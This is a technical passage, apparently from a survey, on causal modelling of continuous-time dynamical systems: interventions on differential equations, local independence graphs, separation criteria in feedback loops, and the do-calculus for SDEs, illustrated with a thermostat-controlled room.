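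The generator must also be identifiable from the data, which it is not if the data come only from a well-controlled room. An observer who sees only the room under U = −X learns that deviations decay at a rate of 2 per hour. The walls and the heater might each contribute 1, the walls might contribute all 2 because the heater is broken, or the heater might contribute all 2 because the walls are perfectly insulated. Disconnecting the controller for an hour would leave a mean excess of 0.368, 0.135 or 1 respectively. The observer cannot distinguish these cases because the heater was always set to −X.

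### Transient and lasting effects

*Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem in medical trials. The measured effect of a treatment depends on when researchers measure it, and a standard causal graph does not distinguish an effect that will fade from one that will last. In one example, a treatment on day 10 cuts a tumour's volume by 60%. The tumour then follows its original growth curve with a ten-day delay and reaches the same final size.

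They propose a second kind of null effect. An intervention has no effect on the dynamics if the untreated system, started from some other state or at some other time, would have followed the same average path. The treatment on day 10 meets this condition. Lowering the maximum volume that the environment can support does not, because the tumour then follows a path that the untreated system could not have followed. They argue that, in general, changing a state does not affect the dynamics, which change only when an intervention changes a parameter or some other cause that the system does not affect.

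In the room example, once the controller is back on, the hour without it has delayed the room's mean temperature by half an hour. The mean excess is then 0.368, which a room with uninterrupted control reaches after 30 minutes, and from then on the interrupted room follows the same curve 30 minutes behind. Pushing X up by 1 at the start causes a 21-minute delay, the time the controlled room takes to halve a deviation. Moving the target isn't equivalent to a delay, because no starting temperature makes the original room settle at half a degree.

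The distinction between interventions that change the dynamics and those that change only the state is useful, but it does not determine whether an intervention has a lasting effect on the mean. Holding U at 0 permanently changes the dynamics, yet the mean temperature still returns to the target. The lasting effect is an increase in variance from 1/4 to 1/2, which a comparison of means would miss. In a perfectly insulated room with no controller, where dX = dW, a single push of one degree shifts the mean permanently without changing the equation. Steele and colleagues recognise that a change of state can have a lasting effect by moving a system to a different resting point that its equations already allowed.

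If influence is measured by long-run effects, a temporary override of the room's controller has no influence, even though it may have noticeably changed the temperature during the hour it lasted.

### Interventions that make no sense

Deleting an equation from a model can leave one that describes no possible system. Suppose a cart's position x and velocity v obey dx/dt = v and dv/dt = force, and an intervention replaces the first equation with x = 0 but keeps the second. Under a steady force, v then grows without limit while the cart stands still. This contradiction arises because dx/dt = v defines velocity rather than describing a mechanism that someone could switch off.

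Peters and Halpern face this choice in a pair of equations, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = x. If they hold x at 0 and require the remaining equations to hold only at times without any intervention, y is unconstrained during the intervention. They therefore keep the equation for y and drop the one for x. This leaves y at its starting value, which may be 1, so y is no longer the rate of change of x. The same step is harmless in their circuit because the current has a meaning apart from the change in charge. Short-circuiting the capacitor holds its charge at zero while current continues to flow through the coil.

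*Causal models for dynamical systems* (2020) states explicitly that holding a variable at c requires setting its initial value to c and its rate of change to zero. A single physical change can also require changes to several equations. In the paper's predator–prey model, changing the rate of one reaction alters a single equation, but changing the rate of another, which involves both species, alters two. If only one of those two were altered, the predators would grow by eating prey that the model never removes from the prey population.

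Conserved quantities limit which variables an experimenter can set together. Boeken and Mooij give the example of a chemical system in which someone fixes both the inflow and the outflow of atoms. If the two differ, atoms must pile up or run out, which may contradict the values of the other variables. In the room, holding X at 0 while the heater runs at U = 1 requires another machine to remove one degree's worth of heat every hour. The equation does not include that machine, and the controller's cost does not include the electricity it uses.

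Boeken and Mooij allow interventions on every variable except the noise processes that drive the equations, for a mathematical reason. In the investor's equation from the first section, the noise term adds up the investor's wealth at each moment multiplied by the next small change in the market noise W. This sum has a well-defined limit for any wealth path that does not depend on future noise, as long as W is a suitable random process. If W is a fixed path, the theory only covers paths whose total up-and-down movement is finite. A recorded path of Brownian motion has infinite total movement over any interval, so the framework does not allow an intervention that replays yesterday's market noise exactly. In the room example, the noise has constant strength, so the sum is just W itself and a replay would cause no difficulty.

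### Which actions count as which interventions

Even a sensible intervention gives no prediction about the world until someone specifies how to carry it out. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a conversation between two researchers. One believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. The other does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. She replies that he must have intervened on A as well and asks him to try again. If she accepts only attempts in which A stays the same, her prediction cannot fail, even if B in fact causes A.

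They then prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. Each of the following requirements on how to match actions with interventions looks reasonable:

- If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the analyst has listed.
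- An action that creates dependencies that the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Together, these requirements mean that no experiment can refute a model that fits the passive data. Suppose an action counts as intervention d but produces a different distribution from the one the model predicts for d. By the last requirement, that distribution respects the graph, so some intervention b in the model, perhaps a complicated one on several variables, would produce it exactly. If b is added to the list, the action counts as b by the first requirement and still counts as d by the third. By the second, b and d must then have the same predicted result, which contradicts the assumption that the prediction for d was wrong.

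The theorem concerns models without feedback, but an engineer in the heated room can protect her model from refutation in the same way. In the table, a heat source of one degree per hour and a one-degree change of target have the same effect on the temperature and opposite effects on the heater. Suppose she predicts from her model that turning a certain dial will raise the target, and so raise both the temperature X and the heater setting U. When the dial is turned, the temperature rises but the heater setting falls. She could conclude that the dial does something else, or she could insist that whoever turned it must also have added a heat source. No result will count against her model unless she decides before the experiment that turning the dial, and doing nothing else she can see, counts as moving the target.

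Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald examine several ways of giving up one of the requirements. One is to count an action as an intervention only if it cuts a variable off from its causes completely. Experiments can then refute a model, but this rule can also reject a model that could have described the results. This can happen when a real action fixes one variable and only alters how another responds to its causes.

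Intervening on a summary of a process introduces another ambiguity. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of two kinds, so raising the total could mean raising either kind or both. The hourly average of the heater setting is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the controller is disconnected and the average of U over the next hour is set to 0.5. Running the heater at U = 1 for the first half-hour and at 0 for the second adds 0.24 degrees to the temperature at the end of the hour. Doing it in the opposite order adds 0.39, because less of the heat has had time to escape. The effect of the intervention is therefore ambiguous in a model whose variables are hourly averages, but not in one that specifies the whole path of U.

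### Rules that a controller cannot follow

The proof that the agency test works assumes that the experimenter can replace a variable's mechanism with any deterministic function of its causes, and the incentive definitions maximise over policies. Every function is acceptable when there are finitely many variables in a fixed order, because the variables can be computed one after another, but not every function is acceptable for a process in continuous time.

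In a perfectly insulated room without noise, the temperature X follows dX/dt = U, where U is set by a thermostat. The thermostat cools at rate −1 if X is at least 0 and heats at rate +1 otherwise. If X starts at 0, it cannot become positive, because it would have to rise through positive values, where the rule makes it fall. Similarly, it cannot become negative, because the rule makes it rise there. X would therefore have to stay at 0, but the rule sets its rate of change there to −1, so no path satisfies the rule.

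The usual way to exclude such cases is the Lipschitz condition, which requires a constant K such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K|x − y| for all x and y

where f is the drift with the policy substituted. A small difference in temperature may then cause only a proportionally small difference in the rate. The rule U = −kX satisfies this with K = k. The thermostat's rate changes by 2 between −0.001 and 0, which already requires K to be at least 2,000, and closer points require an even larger K. Boeken and Mooij use a version for policies that depend on the whole history, in which K multiplies the largest difference between two histories so far. They add a limit on how fast the rate may grow with the state, which rules out equations such as dX/dt = X², whose solution from X = 1 becomes infinite after an hour.

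Without the Lipschitz condition, an intervention can also have more than one outcome. Under dX/dt = √|X|, a room at exactly 0 may stay there for any length of time τ and then warm up as (t − τ)²/4. Peters and Halpern allow for such cases by letting a model assign each intervention a set of outcomes, which may be empty or have several members. This is a coherent notion of a causal model, but the definitions of incentives use expected utility, which is undefined when the set of outcomes is empty.

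If only Lipschitz policies are allowed, some control problems have no optimal policy. Suppose the insulated room has noise, the heater's power U is limited to values between −1 and 1, and the only cost is X² per hour. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation then contains U only in the term V′(x)u, which is smallest at one of the two extremes, so the best controller is the two-setting thermostat, with an average cost of 0.5 per hour. A Lipschitz controller can approximate it by changing steadily from +1 to −1 around the target. With slope 10 its cost is 0.503, and steeper slopes bring the cost closer to 0.5 without reaching it, so there is no best Lipschitz policy. The condition for an instrumental control incentive has to hold for every optimal policy. If there are no optimal policies, it holds trivially for every variable, and the agent would count as having an incentive to control all of them,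 including its own noise.

Adding noise is a better remedy. Veretennikov proved in *On strong solutions and explicit formulas for solutions of stochastic integral equations* (1981) that when Brownian noise of constant strength acts in every direction, any bounded drift, even one with jumps, gives a unique solution, apart from some pathological functions. With noise, the room's temperature spends zero total time at exactly 0, so the rule's value there doesn't matter. However, the theorem requires noise in every variable, so it doesn't cover a model that also contains a noise-free quantity, such as the reading of an energy meter. Sokol and Hansen's limit theorem assumes the Lipschitz condition, so linking this thermostat to models with ticks needs a separate argument.

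A unique path does not guarantee a long-run effect. With these numbers, the noisy room with the two-setting thermostat is a process that Beretta discusses. If a heat source adds F degrees per hour, the mean settles at F/(1 − F²), which is 0.67 for F = 0.5 and 4.7 for F = 0.9. When F is 1 or more, the thermostat cannot remove the heat even at full power, and the temperature never settles. Cinquini and colleagues found no such limit for additive interventions in their discrete models, and Beretta presents this as a difference between discrete and continuous time. The thermostat's limited power seems a better explanation, because the discrete models are linear, and a linear controller such as U = −X has no limit on how hard it can cool.

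Without noise, one can relax the definition of a solution. Filippov's *Differential Equations with Discontinuous Righthand Sides* (1988) allows the rate at a jump to take any value between the values on either side. At X = 0 the thermostat may then have any rate from −1 to +1, including 0, and the temperature stays on target. Running the thermostat in ticks of length h gives the same result in the limit, because the temperature alternates between 0 and −h and the path converges to 0 as h shrinks.

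But the heater setting doesn't converge as the ticks get shorter. It keeps alternating between −1 and +1, so an effort penalty of U²/3 stays at 1/3 per hour. Filippov's relaxed solution has an average setting of 0, and putting that average into the formula would give a penalty of 0. The relaxed solution therefore determines the temperature but not the utility.

Filippov's definition of a solution does not always give a single path. Suppose an experimenter rewires the heater so that it cools when it should heat, as in the test that rules out an ordinary thermostat as an agent. X then changes at a rate of +1 if X is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Under Filippov's definition, a room at exactly 0 can stay there for any length of time and then drift in either direction. The experimenter therefore has no single path after the rewiring to compare with the thermostat's performance before it.

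### Strategies that react at once

With several controllers, a policy can also fail because it responds to the others without delay. For example, suppose two neighbours share a boiler. Each starts with the heating low, keeps it low if both have kept it low at every earlier moment, and otherwise turns it up. If time advances in discrete ticks, both start low, so both stay low at the next tick and at every tick after that.

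In continuous time this outcome is still possible, but so are others. Suppose both neighbours keep the heating low up to and including hour three, and high at all times after that. At any moment after hour three, there is an earlier moment, also after hour three, at which the heating was high, so each neighbour is following the rule. Neither was the first to break the agreement, because there is no first moment after hour three. The switch could equally happen at any other hour, and the rules do not determine which.

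Other rules have no outcome in continuous time. Suppose one neighbour decides to set the heating low at time 0 and, at every later time, to set it high if it has never been high before and low otherwise. With discrete ticks, the heating is high at the first tick after the start and low from then on. In continuous time, if the heating were high at some time t, it would have been low at all earlier times. The rule would then have made it high at t/2, which is a contradiction. The heating can't stay low throughout either, because the rule would then require it to be high at every time after 0.

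Simon and Stinchcombe, in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (1989), treat continuous time as discrete time with an infinitely fine grid. They admit only strategies whose outcomes converge to the same limit for every sequence of increasingly fine grids, and take that limit as the outcome. For the two neighbours, the limit is low heating forever. The rule "do the opposite of what you did last" has no limit, so they exclude it. The two-setting thermostat in a room without noise also fails if the outcome includes the heater setting, because the settings do not converge, even though the temperatures do.

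An analyst can also require every controller to wait for some fixed delay d before it responds. The history up to now then determines what every controller does for the next d hours, so the analyst can compute the outcome one stretch at a time. This is close to how real equipment works, since sensors take time to warm up and boilers take time to fire. In the insulated room without noise, a thermostat with a one-minute delay makes the temperature swing a sixtieth of a degree either side of the target every four minutes. Halving the delay halves the swings and doubles how often the heater switches.

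## Drawing the arrows with local independence

Applying the discrete definitions to the heated room requires deciding which arrows its causal graph contains. An engineer who knows the equations can work out the arrows from which quantities appear in which equation. If the engineer has only a record of the temperature and the heater setting, they need a criterion to check against the data. Local independence is a well-developed criterion for continuous time. A process B is locally independent of a process A if A's past adds nothing to the forecast of B's immediate change, given the other histories considered, which usually include B's own.

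Schweder introduced local independence in 1970 for a class of Markov processes, whose future depends on the past only through the present state, and Aalen later extended it to a much broader class. In *Graphical Models for Marked Point Processes based on Local Independence*, Didelez (2007) developed graphs with one node per process and rules for reading them. In *Markov equivalence of marginalized local independence graphs*, Mogensen and Hansen (2018) extended the graphs to systems where some processes are unobserved.

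### Forecasting the next instant

Didelez's simplest example comes from a study of women in whom two events could occur, the onset of menopause and a particular skin disease. The intensity of an event is its rate given the history so far. If N(t) counts the events up to time t, the intensity λ(t) satisfies

λ(t) dt = E(dN(t) | history before t)

The study found that the intensity of the skin disease was higher after menopause, while the intensity of menopause did not depend on the disease.

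Suppose, with invented numbers, that menopause has a rate of 0.1 per year, and that a disease has a rate of 0.01 per year before menopause and 0.03 after it. If a woman is still free of the disease after ten years, a forecaster who knows nothing about her menopause history estimates a 60% chance that menopause has started, and so a disease rate of 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.022. Learning that history changes the rate to 0.01 if menopause has not started or 0.03 if it has, so the disease locally depends on menopause. If menopause has not started, its rate is 0.1 whatever the forecaster learns about the disease, so menopause is locally independent of the disease. The graph therefore has one arrow, from menopause to disease. Ordinary statistical independence cannot express this direction because it is symmetric, and the times of the two events are dependent.

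For an SDE, the drift takes the place of the intensity. Mogensen and Hansen (2020), in *Graphical modeling of stochastic processes driven by correlated errors*, call β locally independent of α given a set of processes C if, at every time t,

E(λ_β(t) | history of C) = E(λ_β(t) | history of C and α)

where λ_β is the drift of β.

Under the definition, a heater with the controller U = −X has no influence on the room, even though the drift of the temperature is −X + U. The history of U is the history of X with the sign reversed, so it adds nothing to the forecast. Both papers exclude such cases. Didelez requires the processes to be different enough that any information shared by two groups of them comes from a process that belongs to both groups. Mogensen and Hansen require enough noise that no combination of the processes is free of it.

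Suppose instead that the heater takes time to respond and that its setting also fluctuates at random:

dU = −4(U + X) dt + 3 dB

B is a second Brownian motion, independent of the one that disturbs the room. The setting now moves toward −X at a rate of 4 per hour. Someone who sees only the temperature can estimate U, but not exactly. The Kalman–Bucy filter, the standard method for such estimates, gives an error variance P that obeys dP/dt = −8P + 9 − P² and settles at 1. Without the heater's history, a forecast of the temperature's drift is therefore typically wrong by 1 degree per hour, so the graph has an arrow from U to X. The same calculation in the other direction gives an error variance of 3/8 for the temperature, which makes the forecast of the heater's drift typically wrong by about 2.4 per hour, so there is also an arrow from X to U.

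The two arrows form a cycle, which causes no difficulty because each arrow runs from the past of one process to the immediate future of the other, so neither process has to come first. If one disturbance, such as a voltage dip, hit both processes at the same moment, Mogensen and Hansen would record it with a separate type of edge.

The definition also covers systems that mix the two kinds of process. In *Dealing with death when studying disease or physiological marker* (2016), a medical marker follows an SDE and its current value affects the patient's risk of death. The marker's drift doesn't depend on whether the patient has died, so the influence again runs in one direction, from the marker to death.

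### Reading a graph when a process is hidden

A local independence graph leaves out the arrow from α to β when β is locally independent of α given all the other processes. Didelez illustrates it with a programme in which nurses visit elderly people at home. The visits affect how often a person goes to hospital. Hospital admissions and health affect each other, and both affect the risk of death. The availability of nurses alone determines when the visits take place. While the person is alive, the graph is:

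visits → admissions ⇄ health, with admissions → death and health → death

There is no arrow from visits to death, because someone who knows the history of admissions and health can ignore the visits when predicting the immediate risk of death. The visits can still change a person's chance of being alive next year by changing the rate of admissions. In *Noncausality in Continuous Time*, Fougere and Florens (1996) distinguish instantaneous noncausality from global noncausality, which concerns longer horizons.

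If some histories are missing, δ-separation tells us which local independencies remain. To check whether B is locally independent of A given C, follow every trail from A to B whose last arrow points into B. A trail may run along an arrow in either direction but cannot visit a process twice. C blocks the trail if either of these holds:

- The trail passes through a process in C where two arrows do not meet head to head.
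- Two arrows meet head to head at a process, and neither that process nor any of its descendants is in C.

If C blocks every such trail, B is locally independent of A given C and B's own past, under mild conditions.

Three trails lead from visits to death. Knowing the admissions blocks visits → admissions → death and visits → admissions → health → death. In the third, visits → admissions ← health → death, two arrows point into admissions, so knowing the admissions opens the trail and only knowing the person's health blocks it. If nobody records health, the visits help forecast death even though they have no direct effect on it.

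Some invented numbers show why. Half the people are frail, with a death rate of 0.3 per year, and the others are robust, with a rate of 0.1. A frail person has a 50% chance of going to hospital, with or without a visit. A robust person has a 20% chance without a visit and 5% after one, because the nurse treats minor problems at home. Frail people make up 71% of the hospital patients who had no visit and 91% of those who had one. The average death rates in these two groups are 0.243 and 0.282 per year, so the visits appear to increase the risk of death.

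Didelez finds this surprising because nothing confounds the visits, whose timing does not depend on health. The false dependence appears because the forecaster conditions on admissions, which both visits and health affect.

Mogensen and Hansen (2018) represent a hidden common cause by an edge with two heads. When health is hidden, the graph becomes visits → admissions → death, plus admissions ↔ death. Their rule for reading such graphs, μ-separation, is similar to δ-separation, except that a route may pass through a process more than once and the forecaster knows B's own past only if B is in C. Under this rule, no choice of C makes death locally independent of visits. Tests of local independence on the three recorded processes therefore cannot show that the direct arrow from visits to death is missing.

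In other graphs, a test can remove a false arrow. Mogensen (2020), in *Causal screening in dynamical systems*, discusses processes whose events trigger further events, like earthquakes and aftershocks. When a hidden process triggers events in two others, each helps predict the other even though there is no effect between them. If a further process affects the first of the two but its past doesn't help predict the second, there is probably no arrow from the first to the second. Ruling out an arrow the other way would need a separate test. With many processes, this kind of reasoning takes a lot of computation. Mogensen (2023), in *Weak equivalence of local independence graphs*, proves that deciding whether two graphs with hidden processes imply the same local independencies is coNP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely.

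### When an arrow is a cause

Didelez warns that the arrows are not causal without further assumptions, because they describe forecasts from observations, not what happens after someone intervenes. One sufficient assumption is that the graph includes every relevant process, but this is hard to believe for the home visits, because illnesses or the death of a partner could matter too.

Røysland, Ryalen and colleagues (2022) state the assumption more precisely in *Graphical criteria for the identification of marginal causal effects*. Their model is "causally valid" for an intervention on a process if replacing that process's intensity leaves every other intensity the same function of the history. This is the continuous-time counterpart of replacing one equation in an SCM and keeping the rest.

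Causal validity lets us predict the result of an intervention by reweighting the records. Suppose nurses visit at a rate of one per month and we want to know what would happen if they came twice as often. We weight each person's record for the month by multiplying 2 for every visit by e^(−1), because the new rate exceeds the old one by 1. People with no visits then count 0.37 times, those with one visit 0.74 times and those with three 2.94 times. The weights average 1, and the weighted records have the statistics of a population with twice as many visits.

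This works only if the records contain some examples of what the new policy would do. If a room was always controlled by U = −X, its record has no examples of what any other controller would do.

Røysland and colleagues also give a graphical condition under which a model can safely ignore a hidden process. Health meets this condition for an intervention on visits, because health doesn't affect when visits happen. With the numbers above, the death rate averaged over everyone, in or out of hospital, is 0.2 per year with or without a visit. Replacing the visit schedule in a model without health therefore gives the right prediction, even though that model has a false arrow from visits to death. The condition fails for an intervention on admissions, because health affects both admissions and death.

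A missing arrow can also mislead. Røysland and colleagues construct two events that can each happen once, and a hidden condition that doubles the rate of both. The first event is evidence that the hidden condition is present, which would raise an observer's estimate of the second event's rate, but it also lowers that rate directly by exactly enough to cancel the increase. In an example where both rates start at 1 per hour without the condition, and the condition is present half the time, an observer who has not seen the second event after an hour estimates its rate as 1.12 per hour, whether or not the first event has happened. There is therefore no arrow from the first event to the second. But if someone prevents the first event, the estimate becomes 1.27, because the first event's absence is no longer evidence that the hidden condition is absent.

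Such exact cancellation violates faithfulness, the assumption that the graph accounts for every independence in the data. *Faithful graphical representations of local independence* (Mogensen, 2023) shows that a much weaker assumption is enough to recover the graph when no process is hidden. Cancellation still matters in controlled systems, because a good controller is built to cancel disturbances.

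Knudsen, Rytgaard and Martinussen (2026), in *Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models*, extend the causal reading from when an event happens to which event happens. In their example, patients with incurable cancer of the oesophagus may need a procedure to help them swallow. The intervention changes only whether the procedure is a stent or something else, not when the patient has it. This is close to a decision in an influence diagram, except that it happens at an unscheduled time. They prove that the result of the intervention can be predicted from observed data if no unmeasured process affects both the mechanism that the intervention replaces and a competing or later mechanism that it leaves unchanged.

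That condition concerns unmeasured processes, so the data alone cannot establish it. Røysland (2012), in *Counterfactual analyses with graphical models based on local independence*, says that whether a model gives the right distribution after a hypothetical intervention is generally not testable. An operator who can perform the intervention is better able to check this.

### Smooth processes lose their arrows

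Without random fluctuations, the slow heater follows dU/dt = −4(U + X). The temperature still drives the setting, but the setting's path is now smooth, so anyone who has watched it up to now knows its current slope. If the setting is −0.5 and falling at 2 per hour, the forecast for the next instant is that it will keep falling at 2 per hour. Learning that the room is 1 degree too warm doesn't change that forecast. The heater is therefore locally independent of the temperature that controls it.

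Boeken and Mooij credit the general result to Comte and Renault (1996), in *Noncausality in Continuous Time Models*. If B is differentiable, its rate of change is

B′(t) = lim (B(t) − B(t − h))/h as h → 0

and the right side uses only B's own past. No other process can improve a forecast that is already exact. For a moving cart, this means that velocity appears not to drive position.

The other arrow in the room example also disappears. The temperature's history and the heater's starting value together determine every later heater setting, so the heater's history adds no further information. The graph would then show a working thermostat and the room it heats as two unconnected nodes.

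Dividing time into ticks hides this problem but doesn't solve it. If the heater updates once a minute, you can work out the temperature one tick ago from its past settings, but not the temperature now. The latest temperature therefore improves the forecast of the heater's rate of change, typically by about 0.52 per hour. With one-second ticks, the improvement is 0.067 per hour. It goes to zero as the ticks get shorter, so the arrow is present at every tick length but not in the continuous-time limit.

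Local independence is defined using B's rate of change because, if B has a continuous path, its own past already determines its value at time t, which is the limit of the values just before t. Boeken and Mooij, citing work by Christgau and colleagues, point out that this value is therefore trivially independent of A's past, given the histories of B and the other processes before t, even if B is very noisy. For the room with a noisy heater, a definition based on values instead of rates of change would delete both arrows.

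The formula also fails for events without a fixed schedule, because the probability of an event at exactly time t is zero. Didelez uses such a formula only as informal shorthand for the change over the next instant. *A general dynamical statistical model with possible causal interpretation* (2007) says that a condition based on conditional independence is generally void in continuous time. The definitions that use drift or intensity avoid this problem because they divide the expected change by the length of the interval before shrinking it to zero.

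### Three ways to recover the arrow

One solution for smooth processes is to model the rate of change. If a motor and gusts of wind push the cart, its velocity v might follow dv = (F − v) dt + dW, where F is the motor's force. The velocity has its own noise, which makes it too jagged for its past to reveal F, so the arrow from force to velocity appears. Position is the accumulated velocity. This approach fails for the smooth heater, whose rate of change is −4(U + X). The only noise in that rate comes from the temperature, so the rate's history and the starting setting still reveal the temperature exactly.

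The test can also leave out the target's own past, as Mogensen and Hansen's 2018 definition allows. The temperature's history then improves the forecast of the smooth heater, which restores the arrow. But this also produces false arrows. For example, a heater might ignore the temperature and follow dU = −4U dt + 3 dB. A forecaster who cannot see its past settings can infer from a warming room that the setting is probably high and will soon fall, so the temperature helps forecast the heater even though the heater does not respond to it. In μ-separation terms, the path X ← U → U stays open unless the forecaster knows U's past. If that past is left out, the test cannot distinguish a thermostat from a heater that warms the room at random.

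The remaining option is to read the arrows from the equations. Boeken and Mooij draw an arrow from A to B whenever changing A changes the mechanism in B's equation. Since −4(U + X) depends on X, there is an arrow from temperature to heater, with or without noise. Boeken and Mooij show that, for equations with a drift and the usual kinds of noise, if there is no arrow from A to B, then B is locally independent of A given all the other processes. The converse fails for the smooth heater, which is locally independent of temperature even though the arrow is present.

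This requires causal equations, which forecasts alone cannot provide. An engineer can check them by experiment, for example by warming the thermostat's sensor by hand. The setting will then begin to fall faster, although no one could have predicted when from the setting's past.

### Local independence as a definition of influence

For events and for SDEs with noise in every process, local independence compares finite rates, so it passes the test of having a finite, nonzero limit. For the smooth heater, the limit is zero and the influence disappears, so local independence also fails the test against calling nothing an influence. Hidden processes cause the opposite problem by adding arrows between processes that have no effect on each other. The definition involves no sampling grid, but data are sampled on one, and Boeken and Mooij warn that independencies in the continuous system may not hold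 in the sampled data.

Arrows read from causal equations avoid these particular failures, and the equations also give each arrow a size. In the room, the derivative of the temperature's drift with respect to U is 1, and the derivative of the heater's drift with respect to X is −4. An analyst applying the incentive definitions or the agency test should therefore define influence by the equations, and use local independence to test for arrows where the processes are noisy enough.

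Statistical tests exist for both kinds of process. In *Nonparametric Conditional Local Independence Testing*, Christgau, Petersen and Hansen (2022) developed a test for event counts that does not assume a particular formula for the rates. *Conditional Local Independence Testing for Itô processes* (2025) covers processes driven by Brownian motion.

How long such a test takes depends on the noise. In the room with a noisy heater, even an engineer who knows the rest of the model must estimate the effect of U on X from the part of U that cannot be inferred from the temperature's history. That part has variance P, so after T hours the estimated effect is about √(PT) standard errors from zero. With P = 1, it takes four hours to reach two standard errors. If the heater's noise falls from 3 to 0.3, P falls to about 0.011 and the test takes 15 days, even though the heater's effect on the room is unchanged.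 If the heater has no noise, the test cannot detect the effect, however long the record. Sampling more often doesn't help much, because the amount of information depends on the length of the record and not on the number of measurements, but the engineer can shorten the test by deliberately varying the heater's setting.

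## Handling feedback loops and choosing a time step

The definitions of incentives and agency do not allow a loop like the one between the room's temperature and its heater. Attaching times to the variables removes the loop, because the temperature at noon affects the heater at 12:01, which affects the temperature at 12:02. The modeler then has to choose how far apart these times should be.

Reisach and colleagues argue that every causal graph needs to specify times, using the common textbook graph aspirin → headache as an example. Aspirin affects later headaches, but a headache is also a reason to take aspirin. If the graph is about aspirin at noon and a headache at one o'clock, the missing arrow from headache to aspirin follows from the order of events and adds no information. If it is about a whole day, the missing arrow means that headaches never lead people to take aspirin, which is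 false. The graph doesn't show which of these its author meant. Reisach and colleagues therefore define each variable by the times it covers.

### Three graphs of one room

Take the room with the slow, noisy heater from the previous section:

dX = (−X + U) dt + dW

dU = −4(U + X) dt + 3 dB

Suppose an engineer watches it for two hours. Boeken and Mooij connect three graphs of such a system.

Each node in the process graph, which they call the summary graph, is the whole two-hour path of one process. The room's graph has two nodes, X and U, with an arrow in each direction between them.

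The Euler graph takes its name from Euler's method, which advances a differential equation in small steps. It has a node for each process at each tick. The temperature and the heater setting at one tick each have arrows to both the temperature and the heater setting at the next tick. All arrows point forward in time, so the graph has no loops.

The time-split graph divides each path into a few intervals. With a cut after one hour, the graph has one node for the temperature and one for the heater setting during each hour. Arrows between the hours run only from the first to the second. Within each hour, the temperature and the heater still affect each other, so each hour contains a loop.

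| Graph | Nodes for two hours | Loops | Holding the heater at 0 for the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 2 | one | changes part of a node |
| Euler, one-minute ticks | 242 | none | changes 60 nodes |
| Time-split, cut at one hour | 4 | one per hour | changes one node |

Only the Euler graph meets the requirement of the discrete definitions. Unlike the other graphs, it is an approximation, because it replaces the differential equation with steps, and its size depends on an arbitrary tick length.

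### Separation inside a loop

A causal graph shows which variables carry no further information about each other once others are known. In graphs without loops, the standard rule for finding them is d-separation. It uses the same two blocking conditions as δ-separation but applies them to every trail between A and B, whichever way the last arrow points. If C blocks all these trails, A and B are independent given C.

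This rule can fail when variables in a loop settle simultaneously. Suppose two neighbouring flats each have heating that partly copies the temperature next door. Their temperatures, measured from normal, settle at

A = rB + noise and B = sA + noise

The strengths r and s are independent, and each is 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. The two noise terms are independent and standard normal. The graph is r → A ⇄ B ← s. Given A and B, r and s are d-separated. For instance, the trail r → A → B ← s is blocked at A because A is known and the arrows there do not meet head to head.

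Yet r and s are dependent. The probability density of the two temperatures contains the factor |1 − rs|, which is 0.36 if both strengths are 0.8 and 1 otherwise. Suppose both flats are exactly at their normal temperature. The probability that r is 0.8 is then still 50% if s is 0, but falls to 0.36/1.36, or 26%, if s is 0.8. Two flats that copy each other amplify every disturbance, so finding both at their normal temperature is evidence against strong copying in both directions.

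σ-separation corrects the rule. It treats as one loop any set of nodes that can all reach one another along arrows. A known node where the arrows do not meet head to head blocks a trail only if the trail leaves it along an arrow to a node outside its loop. On r → A → B ← s, the arrow from A leads to B, in the same loop, so A does not block the trail. The arrows at B meet head to head, and B is known, so B leaves the trail open. σ-separation therefore does not imply that r and s are independent.

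The correction is expensive. Inside a loop, σ-separation never implies that two nodes are independent, whatever else is known. Suppose the engineer models the heating in more detail, as a loop of four noisy processes:

room → sensor → boiler → radiator → room

The d-separation criterion implies that the room's path is independent of the boiler's, given the complete paths of the sensor and the radiator, but σ-separation does not guarantee this.

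For this system, Boeken and Mooij prove that d-separation gives the right answer. Their theorem covers SDEs with Brownian noise of constant strength, provided that the noise reaches every process and every combination of processes. The two flats show why time matters. If each flat follows its neighbour with a lag, the next value of A depends on r and the present temperatures, and that of B on s and the present temperatures. The probability of the two complete paths is then a factor containing r times a factor containing s. There is no factor |1 − rs|, so r and s remain independent given the paths.

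The proof uses the Euler graph, which has no loops, so d-separation is valid in it. Any d-separation in the process graph also holds in the Euler graph. Boeken and Mooij then let the ticks shrink. An independence can disappear in a limit, so they need a strong form of convergence, in which the largest difference in the probability of any event goes to zero. Paths that stay constant between ticks and then jump never converge in this sense, because the true paths are continuous. Boeken and Mooij avoid this by letting the real noise act between ticks and holding only the drift constant.

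The theorem does not cover the smooth heater, which has no noise of its own. Only the weaker σ-separation result applies to that heater.

### Predicting interventions with the do-calculus

The do-calculus consists of three rules for replacing statements about interventions with statements about observations. Boeken and Mooij prove all three for causal SDEs, with σ-separation as the test and whole paths as the variables. To see how they work, add the outdoor temperature O and an energy meter E to the room:

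O → X ⇄ U → E

The first rule drops an irrelevant observation. Given the heater's path U, the outdoor temperature O doesn't help predict the meter reading E, because every trail from O to E leaves the loop through U.

The second rule replaces an action with an observation. If someone forces the heater to follow a fixed timetable, the meter reading has the same distribution as on a day when the heater happened to follow that timetable by itself. The rule does not allow this replacement for the room's temperature. If the heater ran hard by itself, the room was probably cold, but we can't infer that from a forced timetable.

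The third rule lets us drop an irrelevant action, such as resetting the meter, which doesn't change the room. More generally, if no directed path leads from one process to another, intervening on the first has no effect on the second. Missing paths in the process graph therefore have a causal meaning that missing arrows in a local independence graph lack without further assumptions.

When an analyst also conditions on other processes, the second and third rules further require that any history of those processes that could occur without the action can still occur with it.

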